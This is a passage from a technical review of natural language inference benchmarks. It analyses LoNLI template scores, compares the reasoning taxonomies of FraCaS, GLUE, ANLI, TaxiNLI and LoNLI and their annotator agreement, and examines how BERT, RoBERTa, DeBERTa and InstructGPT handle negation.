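| RoBERTa | 90.2% | 68.2% |
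| DeBERTa | 91.3% / 91.1% | 69.9% |
| RoBERTa with the extra datasets | 91.0% | 71.1% |

Every model drops by at least 19 points. DeBERTa is only slightly ahead of the ordinary RoBERTa, and more training data helps a little.

The averages were probably computed on a smaller test suite than the one with 363 templates. *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT*, the 2021 version of the paper, reports exactly the same averages for 194 templates and about 184,000 examples. Weighting its score for each capability by the number of examples reproduces those averages, 59.4% for BERT and 68.2% for RoBERTa. Adding 169 templates would be very unlikely to leave every average unchanged to the first decimal place. The kappa of 0.81 is also the same in both versions, although the earlier version's figure is based on only 970 examples.

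The 2021 version reports the following scores for each capability, in percent.

| Capability | Templates | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 8 | 96 | 90 | 100 |
| Presupposition | 17 | 93 | 92 | 99 |
| Causal | 6 | 70 | 61 | 93 |
| Lexical | 9 | 83 | 85 | 90 |
| Conditional | 2 | 52 | 47 | 82 |
| Relational | 3 | 71 | 75 | 79 |
| Coreference | 8 | 59 | 61 | 74 |
| Boolean | 27 | 64 | 63 | 70 |
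| Comparative | 22 | 64 | 49 | 68 |
| Taxonomic | 6 | 49 | 60 | 68 |
| World knowledge | 5 | 37 | 30 | 68 |
| Negation | 7 | 67 | 69 | 67 |
| Quantifier | 12 | 45 | 45 | 67 |
| Temporal | 24 | 47 | 41 | 61 |
| Numerical | 12 | 31 | 34 | 53 |
| Spatial | 8 | 53 | 40 | 36 |
| Implicature | 19 | 30 | 16 | 35 |

All the models do well on lexical, syntactic and presupposition templates. Tarunesh and colleagues identify comparative, quantifier, numerical, spatial, temporal, taxonomic and implicature templates as harder. The scores for conditionals come from two templates, so they are weak evidence of how the models handle conditionals in general.

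A model can also get a middling score without doing any of the relevant reasoning. In several temporal templates, the model has to work out who was born first from two people's birth years.

| Hypothesis | Correct label | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses "before" or "after" | Entailment | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| Uses "before" or "after" | Contradiction | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Uses "earlier than" or "later than" | Entailment | 93.0% | 99.9% |
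| Uses "earlier than" or "later than" | Contradiction | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Neither model is comparing the years. RoBERTa gets nearly all the entailments right and all the contradictions wrong, so it is probably answering "entailment" almost every time. BERT does the same with "earlier than" and "later than", but shows the opposite pattern with "before" and "after", which mean the same thing. Both models average about 50% on these templates.

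### "Passed", "unsure" and "failed"

Tarunesh and colleagues count a model as passing a template if its accuracy is above 80%, failing if it is below 20%, and "unsure" in between. In the 2021 suite of 194 templates, BERT was "unsure" on 58, DistilBERT on 52 and RoBERTa on 28.

"Unsure" is a slightly misleading name, because a model may consistently get examples with some words right and examples with other words wrong. One template has the premise "{NAME1}, but not {NAME2}, is a {PROFESSION}" and the hypothesis "{NAME2} is a {PROFESSION}". The label is contradiction whatever the profession. But BERT's accuracy varied greatly between professions when the researchers tested each one on 100 examples with men's names and 100 with women's.

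| Profession | Men's names | Women's names |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0% | 1% |
| Poet | 0% | 4% |
| Politician | 2% | 35% |
| Singer | 49% | 77% |
| Teacher | 62% | 63% |
| Doctor | 80% | 77% |
| Professor | 92% | 83% |

Tarunesh and colleagues attribute failures on this kind of template to shallow heuristics like those in HANS. That explanation fits the example with engineers, since the hypothesis repeats the last words of the premise almost exactly. But a heuristic based only on word overlap would give the same wrong answer for professors, so the individual words must matter too.

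The choice of adjective has a similar effect. "Emily is poor. Nancy is poorer." entails that Nancy is poorer than Emily. On this template, BERT scores 0–3% with "big", 56–61% with "tall" and 99–100% with "creepy", and the gender of the names makes little difference. Its average of 56.3% therefore depends heavily on which adjectives are in the list.

### When the label is the problem

An error in a template's label affects up to 1,000 examples at once, and some of the printed labels are doubtful. In one numerical example, the premise is that Martin and Jill are both children of Susan, and the hypothesis is that Susan has at least two children. The hypothesis follows from the premise, but the printed label is contradiction. In a similar template in *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT*, the hypothesis gives too few children and the label makes sense, so the mistake may be in the printed example rather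 than in the data.

Another example states that Evelyn is weaker than Billy but not weaker than Michael. The hypothesis "Evelyn is stronger than Michael" is labeled entailment, but Evelyn and Michael could be equally strong. Both annotators accepted this label, so agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis strictly follows from its premise.

Some distances are also geographically absurd. One premise puts Hartford, Connecticut, 99 miles from Phoenix, Arizona. A model should take the premise as true, but a wrong answer may come from information about American cities in its training data.

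A more serious problem is that two patterns appear twice in the suite, each time with different labels.

| Premise / hypothesis | Category and label | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the balls are purple. / All of the balls are purple. | Quantifier, neutral | 0% | 0% |
| Some of the balls are purple. / All of the balls are purple. | Implicature, contradiction | 100% | 100% |
| A pin and a pitcher are on the table, and Peter asks for the pitcher. / Peter also asks for the pin. | Boolean, neutral | 33.8% | 99.8% |
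| A pin and a pitcher are on the table, and Peter asks for the pitcher. / Peter also asks for the pin. | Implicature, contradiction | 0% | 0% |

Tarunesh and colleagues did this deliberately, to see whether a model reads sentences logically or takes account of what speakers suggest. The test usefully shows that RoBERTa is inconsistent, since it reads "some" as "not all" but doesn't assume that Peter left the pin. As a test of accuracy, though, the arrangement is unfair, because a model that gives a pattern the same answer every time can get only one of its two templates right. Human annotators also split evenly between neutral and entailment on a related example, where the hypothesis is that Jane did *not* ask for the other object.

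### Further training on other datasets

Tarunesh and colleagues tested whether the templates would stay hard for models with further training. They took BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI and trained them further on CLCD, IMPPRES or ANLI. CLCD is a generated dataset about logical connectives, quantifiers and counting, and IMPPRES covers presupposition and implicature. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

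| Capability | BERT: CLCD / IMPPRES / ANLI | RoBERTa: CLCD / IMPPRES / ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | +2.0 / −19.4 / −12.9 | −9.7 / −17.7 / −14.0 |
| Comparative | −2.3 / −12.8 / −16.1 | −11.9 / −16.1 / −17.3 |
| Quantifier | −5.4 / +0.6 / −2.5 | −13.2 / −9.5 / −17.1 |
| Numerical | −15.6 / +8.7 / −4.5 | −28.3 / −13.1 / −24.5 |
| Spatial | +3.9 / 0.0 / −13.4 | −3.7 / −6.0 / −21.1 |
| Temporal | −22.6 / +0.6 / −7.4 | −30.5 / −12.0 / −15.9 |
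| Taxonomic | −3.4 / +12.1 / −4.4 | −12.7 / +4.6 / −16.3 |

Extra training on IMPPRES, which covers implicature, raised BERT's accuracy on implicature by only 2.7 points. Extra training on CLCD improved BERT slightly on Boolean templates but made RoBERTa worse at them. Tarunesh and colleagues conclude that LoNLI remains hard even for models with relevant extra training. They describe the losses from training on ANLI as marginal and larger for BERT, but their figures show larger losses for RoBERTa in all seven of these capabilities.

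The results are weak evidence that the extra datasets lack useful information. RoBERTa got worse when it was trained on ANLI after MNLI, but RoBERTa trained on ANLI together with MNLI, SNLI and FEVER scored 2.9 points higher than RoBERTa trained on MNLI alone. Further training on one narrow dataset can make a model forget some of what it had learned, which may explain much of the drop. CLCD also originally had only two labels, contradiction and non-contradiction, which the researchers had to convert to three.

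### Missing reasoning or unfamiliar templates?

Unfamiliar wording alone can't explain the low scores, because RoBERTa scores 99–100% on syntactic and presupposition templates, which are just as artificial as the rest. Its errors on birth years and on "not" are also too regular to come from general confusion. But a model could have a capability and still fail to apply it to a kind of sentence it has rarely seen, so Tarunesh and colleagues also trained models on LoNLI itself.

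LoNLI's few-shot test fine-tunes RoBERTa on a small share of the examples from every capability and tests it on others. Without MNLI training, the model scored very badly with 1% of the data but close to 100% with 2%, which is at most about 20 examples per template. The version trained on MNLI needed only 1%, except for implicature, numerical, quantifier and taxonomic templates. The conflicting labels probably contribute to the exceptions for implicature and quantifiers, because no amount of training can make both labels predictable.

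The model could not score this high just by memorising which template goes with which label, because the true and false hypotheses in the birth-year templates have the same form and the label depends on the years. After training, the model must therefore be using the years. As with HANS, the model can represent the distinction but didn't learn from MNLI to use it here. We still don't know whether RoBERTa could compare two dates in an ordinary news story, because the training and test examples came from the same templates.

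In the more demanding leave-one-out test, the researchers trained RoBERTa on 16 capabilities and tested it on the one they had left out. Average accuracy on the left-out capability was 64.8% without MNLI training and 70.5% with it. When Boolean was left out, for example, both versions scored 57% on it and about 99% on the others. Results were especially poor for comparative, conditional, coreference, implicature, quantifier, spatial and temporal templates. Tarunesh and colleagues conclude that most capabilities need some information that the others don't provide.

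In the 2021 scores, the MNLI version of RoBERTa averaged about 71% across the 17 capabilities before any training on templates. Compared with that average, training on 16 capabilities seems to have brought no overall gain on the seventeenth, though the comparison is rough because the suites differ in size. This training should have helped if models mainly needed to get used to short sentences full of first names.

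In the bring-one-in test, RoBERTa was trained on a single capability and tested on all of them. Training on unrelated capabilities sometimes helped, raising accuracy by an average of 12.9 points on numerical templates and 10.4 points on spatial ones, though the gains varied widely. The other templates contain hardly any information about numbers or space, so Tarunesh and colleagues suspect that the model picked up accidental patterns. It may have learned to answer "neutral" less often, because neutral is rare in LoNLI, but they don't test this.

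Withholding individual templates from training, as McCoy and colleagues did with HANS, would better separate the two explanations. If a model trained on "before" and "after" could also handle "earlier than" and "later than", it would have learned something about time that doesn't depend on one template.

### Can people predict what a model will get wrong?

*Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* also includes an experiment that the later version leaves out. Ten former contestants in the International Linguistics Olympiad, a language puzzle contest, tried to predict a model's answers to 125 examples from 25 templates. To help, the researchers showed them similar examples with the model's answers and highlighted the words that seemed to have influenced those answers most.

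Participants predicted an average of 58.7 of BERT's answers when the similar examples came from MNLI and 61.4 when they came from other templates. Guessing would give about 42. The figure for RoBERTa was 12.5% higher, or about 69, and the paper concludes that RoBERTa is more predictable. That may be true, but RoBERTa is also right more often, so participants could have predicted it better just by working out the correct label. The RoBERTa round also seems to have come last, when participants had more practice.

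### Later uses

There seem to be no published LoNLI scores for prompted language models. All the results above are for fine-tuned models from 2018–2020, so they don't show how well the leading systems of late 2026 would do.

Researchers have used related methods with newer models. In *TestAug*, Yang, Haque and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write most of the test cases for other models and used a separate check to remove invalid ones. They found that these tests were more varied than hand-made ones and detected more errors. The *TestAug* tests can be used alone or with CheckList and LoNLI. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's ways of altering inputs, such as adding typos, to test large language models.

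LoNLI is also one of about 500 English tasks on which Sileo (2023), in *tasksource*, trained a DeBERTa model. A high LoNLI score for that model would be weak evidence that it has the capabilities LoNLI tests, because RoBERTa needed few examples to master the templates. Newer language models may also have seen LoNLI's examples, which have been public since 2021. Microsoft's *Testing Diverse Reasoning of NLI Systems* (2021) provides the code that generates the examples, so researchers could write new templates to create a new test.

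## Do the taxonomies agree, and can people apply them consistently?

A model's "negation" scores from two studies are comparable only if both studies put similar pairs in that category. The table shows how five schemes classify seven phenomena. The ANLI column refers to a later scheme for Adversarial NLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool a model.

| Phenomenon | FraCaS | GLUE | ANLI | TaxiNLI | LoNLI |
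|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | No section; "no" is under quantifiers | Negation and double negation under logic, negative prefixes under word meaning | One tag, including prefixes | Negation | Negation |
| Quantifiers | The largest section | Split between word meaning and logic | No tag | Quantifier | Quantifier |
| Coreference | Anaphora | Under sentence structure | Coreference, with separate tags for names and family | Coreference | Coreference |
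| Ellipsis | Its own section | Under sentence structure | No tag | Part of syntactic | No separate category |
| Presupposition | No section | Factivity, under word meaning | Shares a tag with implicature | Factivity, for existence and events only | Presupposition, separate from implicature |
| Number | Spread over quantifiers and comparatives | One category under logic | A whole top-level group | Dropped | Numerical |
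| World knowledge | Added as premises when needed | World knowledge, common sense | Facts, plausibility, containment | World, taxonomic | World, taxonomic |

Every scheme includes coreference, but they differ on most other categories. Quantifiers are the largest section of FraCaS, but the ANLI scheme has no tag for them. It instead divides numbers into cardinals, ordinals, counting and numbers used as names. Some of the overlap between schemes exists because GLUE adapted FraCaS and LoNLI extended TaxiNLI.

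### Matching names and different contents

Williams and colleagues, who built the ANLI scheme, list the tags in other schemes that correspond to theirs, but some of the matches are loose. They match their negation tag with the negation category in Naik and colleagues' stress tests. The ANLI tag marks pairs where a reader needs the negation to reach the label, while Naik and colleagues were looking for errors that negation words cause. Williams and colleagues also match their numerical group with TaxiNLI's "mathematical" category, which TaxiNLI had dropped before the main annotation.

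Joshi and colleagues made a similar comparison in TaxiNLI's appendix, sorting GLUE's categories and the broad types from the original ANLI paper under four headings: lexical, syntactic, semantic and pragmatic. They had to put ANLI's "tricky" type under both syntactic and pragmatic, because it includes rearranged sentences as well as guesses about what a writer meant. They put ellipsis under pragmatic, although GLUE treats it as sentence structure. They conclude that the existing categories lack consensus and repeat one another. They also wrongly criticise GLUE for having no temporal category, since there is one in its logic group.

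One ANLI pair shows how these differences affect a score. In shortened form, the premise is that Eduard Schulte was one of the first to warn the Allies of the Holocaust, and the hypothesis is that Schulte was the only person to warn them of Nazi atrocities. The label is contradiction, but the model the writer was trying to fool answered "neutral". The ANLI tags below are the published ones, and the others are an illustration based on each scheme's definitions.

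| Scheme | Categories for the Schulte pair |
|---|---|
| ANLI | Pragmatic, ordinal number |
| FraCaS | Quantifiers, with an extra premise linking the Holocaust to the Nazis |
| GLUE | Quantifiers, world knowledge |
| TaxiNLI | Quantifier, world |
| LoNLI | Quantifier or implicature, world |

The error would lower the model's scores for numbers and pragmatics under the ANLI scheme, but for quantifiers and world knowledge under GLUE or TaxiNLI. None of these choices is clearly wrong, because "one of the first" contains an ordinal, works like a quantifier, and suggests that other people gave warnings too.

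### Adversarial NLI and its 40 tags

Crowd workers wrote ANLI's hypotheses in three rounds. In each round, a worker received a passage and a label and tried to write a hypothesis that would make a particular model choose a different label. The development and test sets contain only examples that the model mislabeled and other people had checked. The passages average about 56 words, compared with about 20 for MNLI premises.

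To find out what these examples require, three researchers independently read pairs from the first round, noted the kinds of inference they saw and merged their lists. The result has 40 tags on up to four levels. For instance, a year that serves as a name can be numerical, then cardinal, then nominal, then a date. The top level has five main groups:

- **Numerical:** quantities, order, counting, dates and ages
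- **Basic:** negation, "and" and "or", comparisons, cause and effect, idioms and related words
- **Reference:** coreference, names and family relationships
- **Tricky:** changes in sentence structure, presupposition and implicature, wordplay and foreign words
- **Reasoning:** outside facts, plausibility, and what contains what

Another group, imperfections, covers spelling mistakes, ambiguous pairs and doubtful labels. One "tricky" tag, exhaustification, seems to be new. It marks pairs where the reader assumes that anything the passage leaves out is false. For example, if a passage names only William Faulkner as the author of a novel, the hypothesis that Two Chainz wrote it counts as a contradiction.

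One expert applied these tags to all 3,200 development pairs. The table gives the share of pairs with at least one tag from each group.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT-large | Several RoBERTa-large models | Several RoBERTa-large models |
| Its NLI training data | SNLI, MNLI | The same, plus FEVER and round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Several genres |
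| Numerical | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

The change of sources is probably the main reason numbers became less common. Numerical tags apply to 39.7% of the Wikipedia pairs and only 3.5% of the fiction pairs, and their share hardly changed between the first two rounds, which both used Wikipedia. Williams and colleagues suggest that each new model was harder to fool with numbers because it had trained on the previous round's examples, which may explain some of the drop.

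The groups also differ in their labels. In round 1, more than half of the pairs with a reasoning tag are neutral, while numerical pairs are mostly entailments or contradictions. A model that rarely answers "neutral" would therefore look bad at reasoning.

### Which types were hardest?

Williams and colleagues tested five models from around 2019–2020 that were trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI. The best, ALBERT-XXLarge, scored 63% on the development pairs. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to the correct label.

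| Model | Numerical | Basic | Reference | Tricky | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| BART-large | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| XLNet-large | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| ELECTRA-large | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

In these figures, "tricky" pairs were the hardest only for ALBERT, although the paper says they were the hardest for all models. Reference was hardest for RoBERTa, BART and XLNet, and the gaps are mostly small.

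Numerical pairs look easiest for every model partly because the results combine all three rounds. Round 1 is much easier (ALBERT scored 76% on it and 57% on each of the other two) and has the largest share of numerical pairs. Within round 1, ALBERT gave the correct label a probability of 0.74 on numerical pairs, slightly less than the 0.76–0.77 it gave on basic, reference and reasoning pairs. Numerical pairs were not clearly easier for ALBERT in the later rounds either.

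Models did poorly on facts, coreference, negation and syntactic changes, which are narrower tags that each apply to at least about a tenth of pairs. They also did poorly on several rarer types, including counting, idioms, presupposition and exhaustification. Williams and colleagues point out that a rare type may be hard in itself or may just have too few training examples.

### Why 91% agreement can be close to chance

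A second expert tagged 300 of the pairs after two practice rounds. In each round, the two experts discussed 20 pairs until they agreed. For each tag, they counted as agreeing on a pair if both used the tag or neither did. Average agreement was 72% for the top-level groups and 91% for the narrower tags.

Williams and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50%, which is correct for a tag that each expert uses on half the pairs. Most tags are much rarer, so chance agreement is higher. Two people who each used a tag at random on 5% of pairs would agree on 90.5% of pairs (0.05² + 0.95²), about as often as the experts agreed on average.

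The kappas below follow from the published agreement percentages and the number of times each expert used the tag.

| Tag | Uses by first / second expert | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical (whole group) | 94 / 112 | 88.6% | 0.75 |
| Reasoning (whole group) | 176 / 226 | 59.1% | 0.10 |
| Negation | 34 / 33 | 94.3% | 0.71 |
| Containment in time | 16 / 5 | 94.3% | 0.16 |
| Coreference | 72 / 109 | 66.2% | 0.21 |
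| Facts | 61 / 174 | 54.8% | 0.17 |
| Presupposition | 19 / 66 | 74.9% | 0.02 |
| Dates used as names | 0 / 14 | 95.3% | 0 |

Negation and containment in time have the same percentage agreement, but only negation has a good kappa. Percentage agreement was 95.3% for dates used as names, even though the first expert never used that tag. For presupposition, the experts agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. Results for negation and number in this dataset are therefore much better supported than results for presupposition or facts.

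Williams and colleagues recognise that percentages can mislead when tags are unevenly distributed, so they also report F1, which combines the share of the first expert's tags that the second also used with the share of the second's tags that the first also used. Average F1 was 0.61 for the top-level groups and 0.44 for all tags. On average, the first expert used 2.25 tags per pair and the second used 3.02, but both used only 1.20 of the 4.07 tags that at least one of them used.

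Dividing 1.20 by 4.07 gives an overlap of about 0.29. The overlap for TaxiNLI is 0.241, though Joshi and colleagues calculated it for each pair and then averaged. TaxiNLI's annotators had fewer categories, which should have made agreement easier, but they were not experts. In both datasets, two trained annotators labeling the same pair mostly chose different categories.

TaxiNLI's agreement was particularly weak for syntactic, relational and world-knowledge pairs. Syntactic is its largest category, so rarity can't fully explain the low agreement there.

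### Letting the dataset decide the category

A benchmark can avoid this problem by taking whole datasets from other researchers, each built to test one phenomenon. *Curriculum* (Chen and Gao, 2022) does this for 36 phenomena, converting datasets into NLI pairs where necessary. Its eight groups are lexical, syntactic, semantic, logical, analytical, commonsense, comprehension and special. The special group contains spatial, temporal, counterfactual and defeasible reasoning (drawing conclusions that new information could overturn).

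The list is the broadest discussed here, but it has no category called presupposition or ellipsis. It also mixes narrow features of language, such as negation, with types of task, such as reading comprehension. Nobody has to decide which category a pair belongs to, but a score for "puns" or "coreference" measures performance on one particular dataset and may reflect that dataset's artefacts.

Chen and Gao therefore ran several checks, first testing models that had not been trained on the new datasets. The predictions of the two models trained only on MNLI correlated negatively with the correct labels for most phenomena. For two models trained on a wider mix of data, including ANLI, the correlations were positive for 28 of the 36 phenomena but above 0.5 for only ten.

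They then gave a RoBERTa model with that wider training 10 to 1,000 examples per label from each dataset. It reached high accuracy on about 64% of the phenomena. But for a third of the phenomena, a model given only the hypothesis also did well, so artefacts could explain the high scores there.

Their last test asked whether the model had learned anything general. They split each dataset into easy and hard examples according to how much seeing the text helped a model predict the label:

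log₂(probability of the correct label with the text) − log₂(probability without it)

A high value means the example is easy, and a negative value means the model gave the correct label less probability after seeing the text. Only eight of the 36 phenomena, including conditionals and comparatives, showed good transfer in both directions between easy and hard examples. For 21 phenomena, accuracy was high when training and test examples were equally difficult and low otherwise.

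| Relational knowledge | Tested on easy | Tested on hard |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on easy | 83% | 38% |
| Trained on hard | 53% | 98% |

The model had scored 90.9% on relational knowledge when easy and "hard" examples were mixed. Accuracy of 98% on the "hard" examples suggests that they are not hard in the ordinary sense. They may follow a different pattern from the easy ones that the model can learn just as readily. So a category may not correspond to a single skill, even when all its examples come from one dataset.

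### Sorting explanations

To decide which phenomenon a pair "needs", an annotator has to imagine how a reader would reach the label. *LiTEx* instead categorizes explanations that people have already written. Its sample contains 1,002 pairs from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which workers explained the given labels. Each pair has three explanations, and each explanation gets one of eight categories.

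| Basis of the explanation | Categories |
|---|---|
| The text | Coreference, syntactic, semantic, pragmatic, absence of mention, logical structure conflict |
| World knowledge | Factual knowledge, inferential knowledge |

"Absence of mention" means the premise doesn't provide some piece of information, which is a common reason for choosing neutral. None of the five schemes in the first table has a category for it. Inferential knowledge covers what people normally do or expect, such as not wearing white to a funeral in some cultures.

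Two annotators who sorted 201 further explanations had a kappa of 0.862. The next table puts this beside the earlier studies.

| Study | What people sorted | Choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoBue and Yates | Statements of background knowledge | One of 20 | Kappa 0.68 |
| Joshi and colleagues | Pairs | Any of 15 | Kappa 0.226, overlap 0.241 |
| Williams and colleagues | Pairs | Any of 40 | F1 0.44, overlap about 0.29 |
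| *LiTEx* | Explanations | One of 8 | Kappa 0.862 |

Agreement was much higher when the reasoning was already written out. But that task is easier and has fewer choices, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the *LiTEx* categories are better than the others. The kappas of 0.73 for GLUE and 0.81 for LoNLI measure agreement on NLI labels, so they don't belong in this table.

Sorting explanations also has a drawback because the category can depend on wording. "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" counts as a logical conflict, while "Tall and short are not the same" counts as semantic, even though the writers may have had the same thought. Because e-SNLI's workers already knew the label, some explanations may be justifications they thought of afterwards.

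### Poor guidelines or several valid routes?

Better instructions help people agree on NLI labels. In *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues gave 100 pairs to nine graduate students in three groups of three. Half the pairs were clear-cut and half were controversial, such as those that depend on whether a "woman" is necessarily a "lady". One group had SNLI's instructions, one had improved instructions that dealt with problems such as coreference, and one had only brief definitions of the labels.

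| Instructions | Agreement on clear-cut pairs | Agreement on controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 50.8 | 38.9 |
| SNLI | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| Improved | 76.7 | 52.5 |

Proper instructions made a large difference, but improving them added less than a point on the controversial pairs. The groups were tiny, and the study is only indirect evidence about taxonomies because it didn't ask anyone to sort pairs by phenomenon.

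The tag counts for ANLI are more direct evidence. The second expert used the facts tag almost three times as often as the first, and the presupposition tag more than three times as often. The experts seem to have differed on how much an inference must depend on a fact or presupposition to deserve the tag, and clearer guidelines could reduce that difference. But they used the tag for related words almost equally often, 67 and 69 times, with a kappa of only about 0.26. They must often have used it on different pairs, which can't be explained by one expert being stricter than the other.

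That could be because there are several valid reasons for the same label. In *LiTEx*, 61.2% of the pairs, and 78% of the entailments, had explanations from more than one category even though everyone was explaining the same label. For one contradiction involving a sweatshirt and a tank top, one worker explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and another that nobody would wear a tank top in Alaska.

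Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, found the same thing in two sets of MNLI pairs where people chose the labels themselves. They compared four annotators in each set. When all four chose the same label, two of them gave the same kind of explanation 76% of the time in one set and 62% in the other.

People can also give the same kind of explanation for different labels. In one pair, the premise is that an author began with hunches about what goes wrong in agency management, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Of eight annotators, four chose neutral and four chose contradiction. Five said that you can't tell from the premise whether the hunches were realistic, and of those five, four chose neutral and one chose contradiction.

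Some of the variation comes from personal habit. Among four annotators who had labelled the same 115 pairs, one relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and two others in 16% and 20%, so the pairs themselves can't account for the difference. Some apparent disagreement must still come from errors in sorting the explanations. Hong and colleagues had one person sort nearly all of them, and a second person who sorted samples of 100 agreed imperfectly with the first, with kappas of 0.79 and 0.83.

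Better guidelines could make the tags more consistent, but a pair could still have more than one correct tag. If an annotator tags a pair as world knowledge, a model may still reach the right label from the meanings of the words, as another person might. Its correct answer then counts towards a capability it didn't use.

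## How do models handle negation, quantifiers and conditionals?

Negation is one of the few categories that annotators apply consistently, with a kappa of 0.71 for the ANLI tag. But model results on it seem to conflict. In Joshi and colleagues' regression on TaxiNLI, negation strongly predicted correct answers from BERT, whereas the models that Williams and colleagues tested on ANLI did poorly on it. This is probably because the two datasets use negation differently.

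### Scope and reversal

A negation cue is a word or part of a word that negates something, such as "not", "never" or the "in-" in "incorrect". Its scope is the part of the sentence it negates. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) contrasts "the person who was at the talk wasn't happy" with "the person who wasn't at the talk was happy". The same cue negates being happy in the first sentence and being at the talk in the second.

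Scope matters because negation reverses many inferences. Anyone who fell off a racehorse fell off a horse, so the specific statement entails the general one. Adding "not" makes the general statement entail the specific one, because anyone who did not fall off a horse did not fall off a racehorse. A second negation with scope over the first restores the original direction, and a negation elsewhere in the sentence has no effect. So a model has to count the negations that apply to the relevant words and reverse the inference only if the count is odd.

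### How often negation matters

Standard NLI datasets rarely test negation. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, used a program to find negation cues in three NLI datasets and in several collections of ordinary English. In the ordinary collections, 9–30% of sentences contained negation. They then read 100 NLI pairs with negation from each dataset and checked whether removing the negation would change the label.

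For a harder test, they took 500 pairs from each dataset and added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. They labelled the resulting 4,500 pairs by hand.

| | RTE | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with negation | 7.2% | 1.2% | 22.6% |
| Negations that don't affect the label | 76% | 48% | 52% |
| RoBERTa on original pairs | 75.8% | 91.6% | 87.9% |
| RoBERTa on original pairs with negation | 78.1% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
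| RoBERTa on the new pairs | 62.5% | 51.9% | 66.7% |
| Always choosing the most common label on the new pairs | 78.9% | 56.5% | 39.3% |

RoBERTa did at least as well on the original pairs with negation as on all the original pairs, but much worse on the new pairs. Hossain and colleagues then added 70% of the new pairs to the training data and tested on the rest. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 75.3% on the SNLI pairs but only from 64.0% to 67.3% on the MNLI pairs, which are longer and more varied.

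### Why TaxiNLI and ANLI seem to disagree

In MNLI, negation often appears in contradiction pairs. The most common label covers 50.2% of the development pairs that contain negation, compared with 35.5% of all development pairs. Hossain and colleagues don't name that label, but their sample of 100 pairs suggests it is contradiction. Readers could ignore 52% of the negations in the sample. The share was 78% in entailment pairs and 83% in neutral pairs, but only 24% in contradictions. These figures imply that contradictions contain about half of the sample's negations and roughly four-fifths of those that matter.

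TaxiNLI takes its pairs from MNLI and counts a negation only if it matters to the inference. Its negation category therefore probably consists mostly of contradictions, so a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction would do well on it.

Other evidence also suggests that models use this cue. Wallace and others, cited by Hossain and colleagues, added negation words to SNLI hypotheses and cut accuracy on entailment and neutral pairs to almost zero. In LoNLI's templates about people and countries, three models got every contradiction with "not" right and every entailment with "not" wrong. However, adding "and false is not true" in Naik and colleagues' stress test mainly produced false neutrals, which is evidence against a simple version of this explanation.

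ANLI's development set contains only pairs that a model labeled incorrectly. If "not" suggests the correct label, a model that relies on this cue labels the pair correctly, so the pair is left out. The cue is therefore likely to be misleading in a large share of ANLI's negation examples. The conflict probably comes from differences in which examples each dataset contains.

### Nested negation

ScoNe (She et al.) tests whether models can do more than count the word "not". It has 1,202 sets of six premise-hypothesis pairs, and the number and scope of the negations vary within each set. The table shows one set, with slightly shortened premises. In each hypothesis, "racehorse" replaces "horse".

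The first column of scores is for DeBERTa trained on MNLI, ANLI and FEVER. The second is for the same model after further training on MoNLI, a dataset that includes single negations but not double ones. The third is for InstructGPT, an early prompted model, with its best prompt.

| Premise | Correct label | DeBERTa | DeBERTa + MoNLI | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cowboy fell off a horse. | Neutral | 82% | 96% | 99% |
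| The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse. | Neutral | 86% | 88% | 97% |
| The cowboy, not very old, was not proud that he fell off a horse. | Neutral | 82% | 100% | 98% |
| There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse. | Neutral | 91% | 9% | 89% |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse. | Entailment | 5% | 100% | 69% |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the event was not important. | Entailment | 5% | 100% | 43% |

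Other sets have the opposite labels, so always giving the same answer would score 50% in every row. DeBERTa's 5% therefore means it nearly always gave the answer that would be correct without the negation. This error differs from answering "contradiction" whenever "not" appears, but training on MNLI could encourage both. In Hossain and colleagues' sample, when the negated words in one sentence had a counterpart in the other, the counterpart was also negative in two-thirds of entailment pairs and under 3% of contradictions. A model could do well on such pairs by checking whether one or both sentences are negative, without reversing an inference.

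After training on MoNLI, DeBERTa correctly reversed the inference under one negation but wrongly reversed it under two, where it scored 9%. Adding ScoNe's training examples raised its accuracy to 100% in all six test conditions. The test pairs swapped different nouns from the training pairs, so the model had learned more than particular words, though the sentence patterns were much the same.

InstructGPT averaged 82%, only 15 points above the 67% that a program would get by ignoring negation altogether. But when She and colleagues asked it to finish short stories in which a negation determined what could sensibly come next, 92% of its endings fitted, so its errors on ScoNe may come partly from the NLI format. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reports that increasing model size had almost no effect on most NLI tests of negation, and that the largest model often did worse.

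### Negation in current models

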